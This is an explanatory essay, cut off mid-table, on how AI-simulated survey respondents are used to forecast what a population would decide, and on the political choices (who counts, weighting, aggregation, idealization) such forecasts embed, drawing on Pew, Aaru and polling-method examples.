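# Political choices inside models that predict what a population would decide

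## What it means to predict a population's decision

A verdict forecast is a model's estimate of what a whole population would decide on a question it has not voted on. The model is usually a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude. A company or research group describes many different people to the model, has it answer as each of them might, and adds up the answers. Firms sell the results as a faster and cheaper kind of opinion research, and political campaigns have begun to use them. Besides predicting people's answers, forecasters must decide whose views count, how to combine them and how well informed to assume people are. Those decisions can change the forecast even when every prediction is right.

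### The Axios and Aaru case

On 19 March 2026 the news site Axios published an interview with Olivia Walton, who founded a maternal health centre at Heartland Forward, a think tank in Arkansas. The interview, *Olivia Walton* (2026), cited findings by a firm named Aaru that a majority of people trust their own doctors and nurses. Aaru produced these findings by simulating a population with AI agents, programs that answer in the role of a person, and did not interview anyone. Axios did not mention this until it updated the story and added an editor's note.

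Heartland Forward's *Maternal Health Poll* (2026) reported thin majorities, with trust in physicians at 52.6 percent and in nurses at 52.1 percent. It presented both groups as trusted "messengers", which is not quite the same as trust in one's own doctor. Heartland Forward's press release (2026) went further, describing Aaru's method as "surveying general-population adults" and announcing "A Clear National Mandate" for more federal funding, longer Medicaid coverage after birth and paid maternity leave. Twelve days later a second story, Axios' *Heartland Forward targets maternal mortality — but Arkansas lags* (2026), repeated the think tank's figure that 88 percent of Americans recognize maternal mortality as a serious issue, which came from the same simulation.

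A real poll might well have found something similar, but "mandate" is the wrong word because voters give mandates, and no voter had taken part. Two organizations produced this statement about what Americans want. Heartland Forward was the commissioning body, meaning it ordered the forecast and used the result. Aaru was the model builder, meaning it made the technical choices.

### Polls, simulated respondents and votes

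A poll collects new answers from people. *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026), a policy statement from the poll-averaging site FiftyPlusOne, defines a poll as a measurement of opinion made by interviewing people whom the pollster selects to represent a population. *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), also defines respondents as human beings and rules out the words "poll" and "survey" for AI-generated data.

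A silicon sample is a set of answers that a language model generates in place of human survey respondents. Lisa Argyle and colleagues introduced the method in *Out of One, Many* (2022). In the simplest version, as described by Nate Silver's publication Silver Bulletin, the builder gives the model a profile, such as a white, college-educated woman in Utah who earns $70,000 a year, asks it the survey question, and repeats this a few thousand times with other profiles. The company Aaru also gives each simulated respondent the news that such a person would probably read, while its competitor Electric Twin averages several predictions per respondent, made with different models and prompts. Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, prefer the term "synthetic responses" because the method does not sample anyone; each answer approximates what a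 person might say.

A digital twin is a simulated respondent built from the recorded traits and past answers of one real person. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) describes in unusual detail how to make one. Pew started with members of its standing panel of randomly selected US adults. It gave the model details such as each member's demographics, voting history and religious attendance, plus 71 variables from an earlier survey on political attitudes. A second model wrote notes on each profile in the role of a social scientist. The twin then took the new survey one question at a time, with its earlier answers in view, and in Spanish if its human counterpart had. Because every twin has a counterpart, Pew could weight the twins as it would weight real panelists and see which groups the model got wrong.

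Defenders of simulation can correctly reply that pollsters use models too. In 2016, the journalist Nate Cohn gave five pollsters the same raw data from one election poll, and their results spanned 5 points, as Leif Weatherby and Benjamin Recht recall in a New York Times essay that The Straits Times reprinted as *It's called 'silicon sampling' and it's going to ruin public opinion polling*. The political choices that matter for forecasts therefore matter for polls as well, and anyone who attacks silicon samples for containing assumptions has to explain why the same objection doesn't apply to polls.

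A better way to distinguish polls from these models is by the information they use. A pollster who reweights is still working with answers that people recently gave. If young Black men who voted for Trump change their minds (Silver's example), a poll that reaches them can detect the change, but a model that infers their views from older patterns will miss it. FiftyPlusOne points out that 50,000 simulated respondents give no more new information about the public than 500 do, since all of them are draws from one model. Some polls mix human and simulated respondents. According to Silver Bulletin, a firm called the Public Sentiment Institute added 114 AI agents to 373 human respondents, so nearly a quarter of its "sample" was simulated.

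A binding vote differs from all of these because voters know they are deciding something, the law fixes beforehand who may vote and what total wins, and the government must act on the count. A verdict forecast has only the force that a commissioning body chooses to give it, and so far that force seems modest. Key (2026), in *It's kind of like magic*, notes a report that Morgan McSweeney, then chief of staff in Downing Street, was experimenting with synthetic voters. But Jon Nash, who co-founded the opinion research company Prime Radiant, told Key that policymakers have little interest in anything synthetic because it lacks credibility.

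Votes also show whether forecasts were right. On the day before the 2024 US election, Aaru's model had Kamala Harris ahead in Michigan, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and she lost all four. If a forecast replaces a vote, there is no count to correct it against.

### From people to a verdict

The model builder first needs training data, which consists of the text the language model learned from and whatever surveys or records describe the population. Predictions about people who rarely appear in either will be guesses.

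The builder then has to decide who has standing, meaning whose preferences count at all, and what weight to give each person or group. The weight is the number that multiplies their predicted answer before the builder adds the answers up. Even the Aaru study involved such a decision, because it included extra simulated respondents for nine Southern states, who would pull a national figure towards the South unless the builder gave them less weight.

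The builder next chooses the options and the aggregation rule, a method for turning many predicted preferences into one verdict, such as simple majority. In Heartland Forward's simulated public, 78.8 percent supported federal funding, 75.7 percent extended Medicaid coverage and 79.2 percent paid leave. Those figures don't show which one the public would pick if the government had money for only one. To predict that, the builder would have to offer a choice among the three and decide whether to count only first choices or second choices too.

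The last of these is idealization, which replaces what people now think with an estimate of what they would think under better conditions, such as more information or discussion. A later poll for the same Heartland Forward project, this time of 1,001 real voters, shows how much this can change a result. According to Axios' *Poll* (2026), 77 percent said maternal health in America needs to improve, and 86 percent said so after the pollster gave them facts about maternal deaths. The rise was larger among people who had known least, and it was 17 points among Trump voters.

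Either figure could count as the public's view. The second seems like a better guide because it reflects better-informed opinion, but someone working for an advocacy project chose the facts. A model builder can likewise choose which facts to give simulated people, and the AI researcher Jan Leike has proposed simulating public deliberation with language models.

### Baum's argument that designers cannot abstain

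The argument that these steps are unavoidable decisions predates the current systems. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2020) examined proposals to have AI systems act on the combined ethical views of society. One of them is coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought further. Such proposals appeal to designers because it seems unfair for a few programmers to impose their ethics on everyone else, and because deferring to society seems to spare designers from doing ethics at all.

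Baum argues that a society has many possible combined views, and that the one a machine produces depends on three decisions.

One political choice is who has standing, meaning whose views the model counts. About a quarter of humanity was under 15 when Baum wrote, and elections leave children out. Future generations raise the same problem on a far larger scale.

Another choice is measurement, the procedure for finding out what each person values. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A self-driving car that learned from her driving would speed, while one that learned from a questionnaire would save fuel, and either could plausibly reflect her true view. The problem also arises in real research. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount future gains and losses, in which the estimated rates ranged from minus 6 percent to infinity, partly because the researchers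 used different methods. Baum treats idealization as a measurement decision too, and doubts that it always improves people's views, because philosophers who reason very carefully sometimes reach conclusions that most people would find appalling.

The remaining question is how to combine individual preferences into one decision. If three people rank three options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Majority voting on pairs produces a cycle, so a decision requires some other rule.

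Baum thinks the designer cannot hand these questions to the system itself, because any process that decides who counts must already count somebody. In the United States and elsewhere, for example, women first got the vote when men voted to give it to them. A system that "figures out" the right electorate likewise starts from an electorate that its designer chose.

This last step is the strongest part of the argument, and it applies to verdict forecasts without much change. But Baum grants that deferring to society can reduce how far designers impose their own views, and that aggregation stops mattering where people agree. The argument therefore shows that a builder must choose, but it does not establish whether a particular choice changes a particular result. Builders may not notice that they are choosing. Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik observe in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics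 and AI Alignment* that methods for aligning AI with human values tend to rely on combining people's views, often implicitly.

### When a modelling choice is political

A modelling choice is political when at least two options are technically defensible, the options can produce different verdicts, and no observable fact shows which option is right. Losing one region's records through a programming error may flip a verdict, but it is a mistake rather than a political choice because it is not technically defensible.

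The condition about facts rules out many choices that look like matters of taste. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) gives an example. The standard procedure is to ask the model for one person's answer at a time and add up the replies. In one test the model gave the same answer 200 times out of 200. When the researchers asked the same model to describe the whole spread of answers, it gave the correct split of 70 to 30. The choice of procedure may well change the predicted decision, but it is not political, because a survey of real people can show which procedure comes closer. The same is true of most of the settings that *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) examines, such as which model to use and how much demographic detail to give it.

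A survey could show what 16-year-olds think about nearly anything, but not whether their answers should count toward the total.

If a commissioning body asks how a referendum next month would turn out under existing law, the law already fixes who can vote, how much each vote counts and the voting rule, so the model's builder only has to predict facts, such as who will turn out. But when no vote is planned, the law doesn't settle whose views a forecast of what a country "would decide" should count, or how to weigh and combine them. A builder who uses the electoral roll for such a forecast has made a choice, even if it is the least controversial one available.

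Some factual choices will also stay unsettled for lack of data. They are still factual, but a model builder who cannot check them can guess whichever answer is convenient.

### An invented example

Suppose a country must either permit or ban a new reproductive technology, and instead of holding a vote, its government orders a forecast of what the population would decide. The country and its numbers are invented. Its adults fall into three groups.

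| Group (invented) | Share of adults | Predicted support for permitting | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 60% | 30.0 points |
| B | 30% | 40% | 12.0 points |
| C | 20% | 35% | 7.0 points |
| Total | 100% | | 49.0% |

Each contribution is the group's share multiplied by its predicted support. The total is less than half, so the verdict is a ban. This verdict is based on one specification, meaning one complete set of modelling choices: every adult is included, all adults have equal weight, there are two options, an option wins with more than half of the total, and the model predicts what people think now.

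Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026) found that simulated respondents differed from human polls by an average of 12 points, so they are not accurate enough to predict a result decided by one point. The invented example assumes the predictions are correct unless otherwise stated, so that any change of verdict comes from a political choice rather than an error.

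We can quickly sort changes to this base case with the test. If support in group A were really 63 percent, the total would be 50.5 percent and the technology would be legal. The consequence is large, but the disagreement is about a fact that interviews with people in group A could settle.

Facts alone cannot settle whether to count citizens who live abroad. Suppose their number equals 1 percent of the adults at home, and all of them favour permitting. Counting them raises support to 49.5 percent and the ban stands, so the choice is not political in this invented country, however strongly people feel about it. If their number equals 3 percent of the adults at home, support reaches 50.5 percent and the verdict changes.

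## Choosing what the model learns from

In the invented country, the verdict was a ban because the model predicted 60, 40 and 35 percent support in the three groups. Those predictions depend on what the builder gave the model to learn from. Choosing a language model also means choosing the text it learned from, its developer's later tuning and the date that text ends. The builder may then train the model further on survey answers, and finally decides what information to give it about each simulated person.

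These choices are mostly factual, but a builder without interviews has no way to rank the defensible options.

Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, published in September 2026, tested how well simulation does when the interviews exist. Pew had its digital twins take three surveys that members of its panel had just answered. The January survey covered the Trump administration, immigration officers and data centers, the March one covered world affairs and the US Constitution, and the April one covered presidential approval, the war with Iran and sleep. Pew compared 6,700 people with their twins in January, 3,398 in March and 4,981 in April. It used only 6,700 of the 8,512 January respondents because of the cost of running Claude Opus 4.6, the Anthropic model behind most of the results. Each twin saw the questions and answers in the same order as its human counterpart.

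The twins were off by an average of 12 points across nearly 300 questions, and by more than 15 points on about 28 percent of them.

### The base model and its text

A language model first learns by predicting the next word in an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet. Many kinds of people discuss almost everything there, so the model can answer questions that no pollster has asked, which makes it attractive to forecasters. But some people hardly appear in the text, or appear mainly in what others write about them. Pew Research Center got some of its worst results for people who rarely or never use the internet.

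The choice of language matters too. Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models*, chose the Czech parliamentary election of 2021 as a hard case, because models learn mainly from English text and nearly all such simulations concern the two-party United States. They wrote their profiles in Czech, and the simulated vote came close to the official result. But they also cite measurements in 14 languages in which political leanings varied with the language. So a builder forecasting for a bilingual country has to decide which language each simulated citizen answers in, unless the builder can copy the choices of human respondents, as Pew could.

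Researchers also choose which model to use. For the January survey, Pew Research Center ran the same 6,700 twins through the same questionnaire on both OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6.

| Percent who say (January 2026) | Real respondents | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| They are dissatisfied with the way things are going in the country | 69 | 70 | 100 |
| Most big issues have clear solutions | 56 | 25 | 57 |
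| Their side has been losing more often than winning | 63 | 63 | 100 |
| Abortion should be legal in all or most cases | 60 | 62 | 48 |
| They approve of Trump very strongly (his 2024 voters only) | 65 | 46 | 88 |

Switching between Opus and GPT changes which side has the majority on some questions, even though their average errors are similar, at 11.4 points for Opus and 13.3 for GPT. This happens on abortion and on the question about clear solutions, where Opus missed by about 30 points. It also happens on Republicans' opinion of the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. In reality, 74 percent of Republicans viewed him favourably. Opus predicted 85 percent, while GPT predicted that 63 percent would view him unfavourably.

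GPT's answers tended to fall at the ends of a scale ("extremely", "not at all") and Opus's in the middle ("somewhat", "about right"). A builder could correct for such a regular pattern. The other errors would be harder to correct, because the questions GPT got nearly right were almost entirely different from the ones Opus got nearly right, and Pew found no topic on which either was reliably better. Pew Research Center's *Appendix B* (2026) lists the questions on which at least one model came within 5 points, including whether immigration officers may cover their faces at work, on which Opus was off by 21 points.

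### Tuning on human feedback

Before releasing a model, developers usually tune it on human feedback. People rate or compare its answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Forecasters have good reason to want a tuned model, because an untuned one may continue a questionnaire instead of answering as the person in the profile. But raters tend to reward polite and accurate answers, while a faithful picture of the public has to include rude and mistaken ones.

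The older evidence is consistent about whose opinions tuned models reflect. In Neruda and colleagues' summary, these models agree most with liberal, well-educated people on high incomes, and misrepresent under-represented groups even when a researcher tells them to answer as a member of the group. A 2025 study listed in *synthetic respondents*, a set of notes on the research literature, found that such tuning suppresses minority opinions.

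John Hagner, a Democratic pollster, told Silver Bulletin that in the early experiments he had heard about, nobody could get simulated respondents to be as racist, sexist or negative as real ones.

*A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) found that twins did worse on questions with a socially desirable answer. The twins were also more willing than their human counterparts to pay taxes for better healthcare, more favourable to regulating fees and surcharges, and more relaxed about hiring by algorithm. These differences are a reason for caution about results like Heartland Forward's, in which large simulated majorities wanted more federal health spending, although Aaru's system is different and may not have the same bias.

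Pew Research Center's twins overstated approval of Trump and support for the war with Iran, so tuned models do not simply produce a liberal public. A more consistent error was that the twins' answers varied too little. Pew found that 47 percent of the questions had at least one answer that no twin chose, while in the human surveys every answer to every question was chosen by at least one person. Two thirds of the questions had an answer that fewer than 1 percent of twins chose, compared with 1 percent of the questions in the human surveys.

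Opus got the overall split on abortion about right, and a simple majority vote would have given the correct result. But 11 percent of real adults wanted abortion to be illegal in all cases, and Opus produced nobody who did, so a forecast that accounts for how strongly people feel would have been wrong.

Synthetic twins also underrepresent people who don't know what they think. Pew Research Center's *How synthetic respondents express certainty and factual knowledge* (2026) found that when a survey offered "not sure" on a matter of opinion, people chose it 16 percent of the time and twins 4 percent. People answered about half of 13 knowledge questions correctly, while twins answered about 80 percent correctly and almost never picked a wrong answer. For example, 98 percent of twins correctly answered that the First Amendment guarantees freedom of the press, compared with 52 percent of people.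 The twins gave these answers even though Pew had told the model that it was realistic for respondents not to know things.

This amounts to idealization that no one chose. A commissioning body may ask what people think now and receive an estimate for a public that knows far more than the real one. Pew tested only finished commercial models, so it is unclear how much of the idealization comes from tuning and how much from the underlying text.

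### The training cutoff

A model's training text stops at a cutoff date, and the model lacks information about later events unless the builder supplies it. A later cutoff makes for better forecasts but makes the method harder to test on past events, because the training text may include their outcomes. Neruda and colleagues simulated an election from October 2021 with models whose text ran to October 2023 or June 2024, so the models could already have learned the result. To see how much of it they had learned, the researchers asked them for the result directly, without any profiles.

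An outdated model mainly misses people who have changed their minds. In January 2026, 37 percent of US adults approved of Trump's performance, and 34 percent did in April. Pew Research Center got 46 percent from the twins both times, close to the real figure in early 2025. The twins were about right for Democrats. The decline had come mostly from Republicans, whose approval had fallen from 84 percent at the start of Trump's term to 69 percent in April 2026. The twins' estimate for Republicans was 88 percent, so the people they missed were almost exactly the Republicans who had stopped approving of him.

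The cutoff can't be the whole explanation, because approval among all adults had already fallen to 40 percent by April 2025 and models had plenty of published polling to learn from. Pew's three surveys contained more than 120 questions that it had asked before, and the average error on those was 12 points, the same as on the surveys as a whole. This gives little support to an idea in Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, which argues that models do poorly on new questions but may have learned a lot about attitudes to Trump from thousands of published polls.

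The twins still made large errors on new events. For the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, they put approval of the American strikes at 48 percent, when it was actually 36 percent. Among Republicans, they put it at 93 percent, when it was actually 67 percent. A quarter of adults had heard a lot about data centers and another quarter had heard nothing at all, but 94 percent of twins answered "a little".

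A builder can fill the gap with recent news, as Aaru does. This is sensible, but the builder then has to choose which stories to include. A survey could establish what people in each group read. Without one, the builder is guessing at the information most likely to move opinion on a new question.

### Survey answers for further training

A builder can continue a model's training on survey answers (fine-tuning) instead of relying on text that people happened to write. The case for this is strong in principle, because the model learns from what a known set of people said when asked, including people who never post anything. But it can still learn only from people who take surveys and from the questions they were asked.

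There is little evidence on whether fine-tuning helps, and it is somewhat discouraging. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on answers from more than 2,000 Americans to 500 questions each. The fine-tuned version did no better overall than the ordinary GPT-4.1 when the ordinary version was shown each person's answers along with the new question. They also tried Centaur, which other researchers had fine-tuned on large human datasets, and found its performance unsatisfactory, possibly because it was built on an older model.

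This is weak evidence about political forecasts. More than half of the 500 questions came from personality tests, and the participants came from Prolific, a website where people take paid studies, so people who stay offline were left out. Fine-tuning on a good political survey might work better.

### The facts about each simulated person

Builders can describe a simulated person in a line or in a hundred pages. Pew used detailed descriptions. Besides the usual demographics and voting history, its basic profile covered marriage and children, state and county, disability, military service, union membership, volunteering, internet use and whether the person had recently moved house. The 71 variables from the earlier survey included views on whether most people can be trusted, whether one must believe in God to be moral, and whether the government should consider cutting future Social Security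 benefits.

Peng and colleagues found that twins built from the full record of 500 answers were not significantly more accurate than twins built from 14 demographic facts alone. They compared the two in 19 studies on subjects from privacy to politics, fixing the questions and measures in advance. They scored accuracy by how close a twin's answer came to its human counterpart's on the question's scale. The full twins scored about 75 percent. Random answers scored 63 percent, and people who answered the same questions twice in an earlier study scored 82 percent.

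The longer record did make the twins better at predicting who would score higher or lower than others on a scale, though the average correlation with the real answers was still only about 0.2 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Peng and colleagues would have had to ask about 180 real people each question first to match that with ordinary machine learning.

But a verdict forecast depends on totals, and the extra detail did not bring the predicted averages closer to the real ones. The researchers calculated that the twins estimated a population average about as well as interviews with ten people would. The results were even weaker on political questions.

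Morris, Leff and Enns report a similar result in *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, based on a comparison with 1,500 real respondents. They added turnout records and an attitude question to their profiles and switched to a newer model, GPT-5, but accuracy did not reliably improve and sometimes fell.

One reason may be that the model gives too much weight to a single fact. In Pew Research Center's March survey, 97 percent of Hispanic twins answered that they were at least somewhat likely to follow the World Cup, compared with 42 percent of Hispanic adults. Among everyone else, the figures were close, at 22 percent of twins and 25 percent of adults. 72 percent of Hispanic twins also rated it extremely important for schools to teach Spanish, compared with 32 percent of Hispanic adults.

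Party membership had the same effect. Among Republican twins, 95 percent had a favourable view of Israel, compared with 58 percent of real Republicans. Among Democratic twins, 86 percent thought billionaires were bad for the country, compared with 45 percent of real Democrats. According to Silver Bulletin, earlier studies had instead found too little difference between the parties, so a builder can't apply a standard correction. Leaving ethnicity or party out of the profile would remove the real differences between groups along with the caricature.

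| Group (Pew's three surveys, Claude Opus 4.6) | Average error in points |
|---|---|
| All adults | 12.4 |
| Republicans and those who lean Republican | 16.1 |
| Democrats and those who lean Democratic | 13.6 |
| Black adults | 15.1 |
| Hispanic adults | 13.9 |
| Asian adults | 13.5 |
| White adults | 12.5 |
| High school education or less | 13.6 |
| Some college | 12.7 |
| College graduates | 11.9 |

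Differences by age and sex were small. Some of the extra error for minorities may be noise, since a survey contains fewer of them and so measures their views less precisely. Small samples can't explain the figure for Republicans, one of the largest groups in the table. The Columbia twins were likewise more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and for political moderates.

The error for all adults is lower than the error for either party, which can happen when mistakes about one party offset mistakes about the other. A builder who checks only the national figure will miss these mistakes, and they can distort that figure if someone changes how much each group counts.

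### How far the tests apply to commercial forecasts

Ben Warner, who co-founded Electric Twin, told Silver Bulletin that academics' failure to make simulation work shows only that their versions don't work, and that a complex system with a lot of time and money behind it may do better. He supplied a comparison in which his firm's method reproduced survey results more accurately than the method from a recent academic paper. He was speaking months before Pew published, and Pew's set-up is much more elaborate than the simple ones he had in mind.

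Part of his argument still holds. Pew's figures allow a rough check on whether Electric Twin's averaging across models would help. The average of Opus and GPT puts strong approval among Trump voters at 67 percent, close to the actual 65. It also correctly shows a majority for legal abortion, at 55 percent. But it puts dissatisfaction with the country at 85 percent, when Opus alone was nearly exact, and it has only 41 percent seeing clear solutions, when a majority actually did. Averaging works when the models err in opposite directions, and nobody can know in advance whether they will on a new question.

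Pew also chose to give up some accuracy by simulating people one by one, because it wanted to see where the individual answers went wrong. It notes that asking a model directly for the percentages in a whole population generally gives better estimates, and that newer models may do better too. A firm that cares only about the total might therefore beat Pew's 12-point error, but outsiders can't tell by how much until firms publish forecasts alongside real surveys.

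Pew also has an interest in the outcome, because it runs human polls. Two days before the results appeared, Deane (2026) promised in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* that "real people, not machines" answer Pew's surveys. Verasight, which published the study by Morris and colleagues, sells surveys of people. These interests are a reason to want replication by others, but the Columbia researchers, who had no polling business to protect, also found large errors.

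### A second data source for group C

Suppose that in the invented country the builder used a language model and a short demographic profile to predict 35 percent support in group C. A second data source, such as an older survey on a related question, raises the prediction to 45 percent. Group C is a fifth of the adults, so its contribution to total support grows from 7.0 to 9.0 percentage points. Total support becomes 51.0 percent, and the verdict changes from a ban to permission.

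Both sources are defensible until someone interviews members of group C about the technology itself. Until then, a builder who knows what the government hopes to hear can choose either source without saying anything false.

A small error would change this invented verdict. With the other groups held fixed, the total passes one half once support exceeds 62 percent in group A, about 43 percent in group B or 40 percent in group C. Underestimating support by slightly more than 2 points in the largest group, or slightly more than 5 in the smallest, is therefore enough. Every group in Pew's table had an average error of at least 11 points.

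## Deciding who counts and for how much

Before adding anything up, the model builder has to decide whether the forecast should cover only the country's adults and whether every adult should count equally. Interviews could settle what group C thinks of the new technology, but not these two questions, and either answer can reverse the predicted ban.

### Drawing the boundary

Builders usually count adults who live in the country, as Pew Research Center did for its digital twins. The argument for this is that residents have to obey the law and live with its consequences whether or not they may vote. A builder who counts only citizens can reply that a country's decisions belong to its members, and that in most countries only citizens could vote on the question anyway. But this leaves out immigrants who have lived there for decades without becoming citizens.

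Registered voters are a convenient group because American election officials keep lists of them and of the elections each person voted in, so the builder can look them up instead of estimating who they are. But the lists omit some adults because they recently moved or never filled in a registration form, which seems a poor reason to ignore their views on a new technology.

Likely voters are the right group for predicting an election, since people who stay at home don't affect the result. But identifying likely voters also requires a prediction. Dimock (2026) explains in *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls* that people predict their own turnout badly because they tend to report what they aspire to do. The problem is worse in midterms and primaries, where turnout is often lower. Predicting turnout must be harder still for a referendum that no one has scheduled, because there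 has been no campaign and nobody will ever find out who would have voted.

Nearly every election leaves out children, foreigners abroad and people not yet born. Children will live with a decision for longer than the adults who make it. A 16-year-old can answer a survey question, but someone else, probably a parent, would have to answer for a four-year-old. People abroad sometimes have more at stake than most residents do. A dam can dry out farms across the border, and patients from neighbouring countries might travel to use a reproductive technology that their own governments ban. But people abroad don't pay for the country's decisions or obey most of its laws, and they don't offer its residents a say in return.

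Future people have the strongest claim to be included based on numbers, but they are the hardest to count. There could be so many that their predicted views would outweigh those of everyone alive, unless the model's builder counted each of them for less. The builder also couldn't interview them to check the predictions. When the decision is whether to permit a reproductive technology, even who the future people are depends on the outcome, since some will exist only if the government permits it.

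A builder can't use an accuracy score to choose among these boundaries, because the score measures how far predicted answers are from the real answers of a group that someone has already chosen. *Random Silicon Sampling* (Sun, Lee and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3.5, a now outdated OpenAI model, to simulate the 5,441 respondents to a large academic survey from before the 2020 US election. In ten runs, between 56.6 and 58.0 percent of the simulated voters chose Joe Biden over Donald Trump, close to the 58.9 percent among the survey's respondents. But Biden won only about 52 percent of the votes cast for the two men in the election, so the same simulation was about 5 points off for the people who voted.

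A dispute over whom to count doesn't always affect the verdict, as the case of citizens abroad showed. In the invented country, 49 percent of adults favour permitting the technology. Suppose an excluded group is *n* times as large as the adult population and a share *q* of it is in favour. Counting that group pushes total support past half when *n* × (*q* − 0.5) is greater than 0.01. If there is one child for every four adults, *n* is 0.25, and counting children changes the verdict once their support passes 54 percent, which is only about 5 points above support among adults.

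### How weights work

Once the builder has chosen whom to count, the total is a weighted mean. For three groups, the formula is:

total support = (*w*A × *p*A + *w*B × *p*B + *w*C × *p*C) ÷ (*w*A + *w*B + *w*C)

Here *p* is the predicted support in each group and *w* is the group's weight. The base case used population shares as the weights.

Pollsters need weights even when they want everyone to count equally, because some people are easier to reach than others. A respondent's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. The essay by Weatherby and Recht in The Straits Times uses the example of a sample that is 80 percent Republican and 20 percent Democratic, in a country that the pollster believes is evenly split. Each Republican gets a weight of 50 ÷ 80, or 0.625, and each Democrat 50 ÷ 20, or 2.5. If 30 percent of the Republicans and 70 percent of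 the Democrats support a policy, weighting raises estimated support from 38 to 50 percent.

A sample can include extra members of a group without giving the group extra influence. When Pew Research Center cut its January sample to save money, it kept every non-Hispanic Asian respondent. It then adjusted the weights so the smaller sample matched the same population benchmarks as the full one.

The choice of traits matters because a pollster can only correct imbalances in traits that the weighting includes. When a trait splits people into two groups, correcting for it changes the result by the error in one group's share times the difference in support between the groups. Suppose graduates are 50 percent of the sample but 35 percent of the population, and their support for a policy is 15 points higher than everyone else's. Weighting by education then lowers estimated support by 0.15 × 15, or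 2.25 points. If graduates and non-graduates supported the policy equally, the correction would change nothing, however unbalanced the sample was.

AAPOR's *2016 Election Polling Report* (2023) found that education correlated strongly with the 2016 presidential vote in key states, where more educated voters were more likely to support Hillary Clinton. Many polls had too many college graduates and did not adjust for this.

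### Matching several traits at once

Correcting a sample on one trait can unbalance it on another, so raking corrects the traits in turn and repeats until they all match the population. In a made-up example, a sample of 100 people has 40 female graduates, 20 other women, 20 male graduates and 20 other men, while the population is half female and 40 percent graduates.

1. The pollster first corrects for sex, multiplying the women by 50 ÷ 60 and the men by 50 ÷ 40. Graduates now make up 58.3 percent of the weighted sample, which is still far too many.
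2. Correcting for education brings graduates down to 40 percent, but women now make up only 46.9 percent.
3. Correcting for sex a second time puts graduates at 40.5 percent. A few more rounds make the remaining errors negligible.

Raking needs only the population total for each trait, which is useful when totals for combinations of traits haven't been published. But because it doesn't use those combined totals, it can match the number of women and the number of graduates while getting the number of female graduates wrong.

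Multilevel regression with poststratification, which statisticians call MRP or "Mister P", works with the combinations directly.

1. The pollster fits a statistical model that predicts people's answers from their traits. "Multilevel" means that the estimate for a small group draws partly on larger, similar groups, so that three unusual respondents can't produce a wild figure.
2. The pollster lists every combination of traits in the population, such as female graduates under 30 in Miami, and uses the model to estimate support in each one.
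3. Poststratification is the adding up. The pollster multiplies each estimate by the number of people who have that combination of traits, sums the results and divides by the whole population.

A verdict forecast can follow the same steps with a language model in place of the regression. People missing from the population table in the last step then have no standing, and the numbers in the table are the weights.

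### Five results from one Florida poll

These choices can change the predicted winner even when pollsters use the same interviews. In September 2016, the New York Times and Siena College polled 867 likely voters in Florida, and Nate Cohn sent the raw data to four other teams. *How four pollsters, and The Upshot, interpreted 867 poll responses* (New York Times, 2016) gives their methods and results.

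| Team | How it adjusted the sample | How it chose likely voters | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margie Omero, Robert Green and Adam Rosenblatt | Matched the voter file on party registration, gender, race and ethnicity | Dropped the 7 percent who said they were unlikely to vote | Clinton by 4 |
| Charles Franklin | Matched a census-based estimate of registered voters on age, sex, education and race | Kept those who said they were "almost certain" to vote | Clinton by 3 |
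| Patrick Ruffini | Matched the voter file on age, race, gender and party registration | Used each person's voting history to estimate turnout | Clinton by 1 |
| New York Times and Siena College | Used an approach similar to Ruffini's | Used an approach similar to Ruffini's | Clinton by 1 |
| Sam Corbett-Davies, Andrew Gelman and David Rothschild | Used MRP, with party registration among the traits | Used voting history, plus a model for newly registered voters | Trump by 1 |

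Gelman (2016), in *Trump +1 in Florida*, attributed his team's result mainly to party registration, because the sample contained more registered Democrats than expected. This can't be the whole explanation, since Ruffini and Omero's team matched party registration too and still had Hillary Clinton ahead. Cohn noticed that Trump did better in the estimates of teams that judged turnout by voting history instead of by what people said they would do.

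Gelman also thought the spread looked bigger than it was. The five leads had a standard deviation of about 2 points, which is about 1 point in either candidate's share of the vote. That is a fair defence of polls as measurements, but a verdict depends only on whether a candidate's share is above or below half.

Trump won Florida by about 1 point. The day after the election, Gelman (2016) wrote that he hadn't taken his team's estimate very seriously because it came from a single poll, but that maybe he should have. One good result out of five doesn't show that his team had the best method.

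### Leads from 1 to 9 points in one national survey

Cohn's teams differed in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell what effect each decision had. In *Poll results depend on pollster choices as much as voters' decisions*, the political scientist Josh Clinton (2024) changed such decisions one at a time, using a single online survey from October 2024. After he removed undecided people and those with missing details, 1,718 registered voters remained.

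| Weighting | Harris's lead in points | Lead after also weighting by stated likelihood of voting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | |
| Demographics of 2016 voters | 7.3 | |
| Demographics of 2022 voters | 8.8 | |
| Demographics of 2020 voters | 9.0 | |
| 2020 demographics and past vote, 15 percent new voters | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| 2020 demographics and past vote, 5 percent new voters | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| 2020 demographics and Pew's party shares | 3.9 | 4.3 |
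| 2020 demographics and Gallup's party shares | 0.9 | 1.3 |

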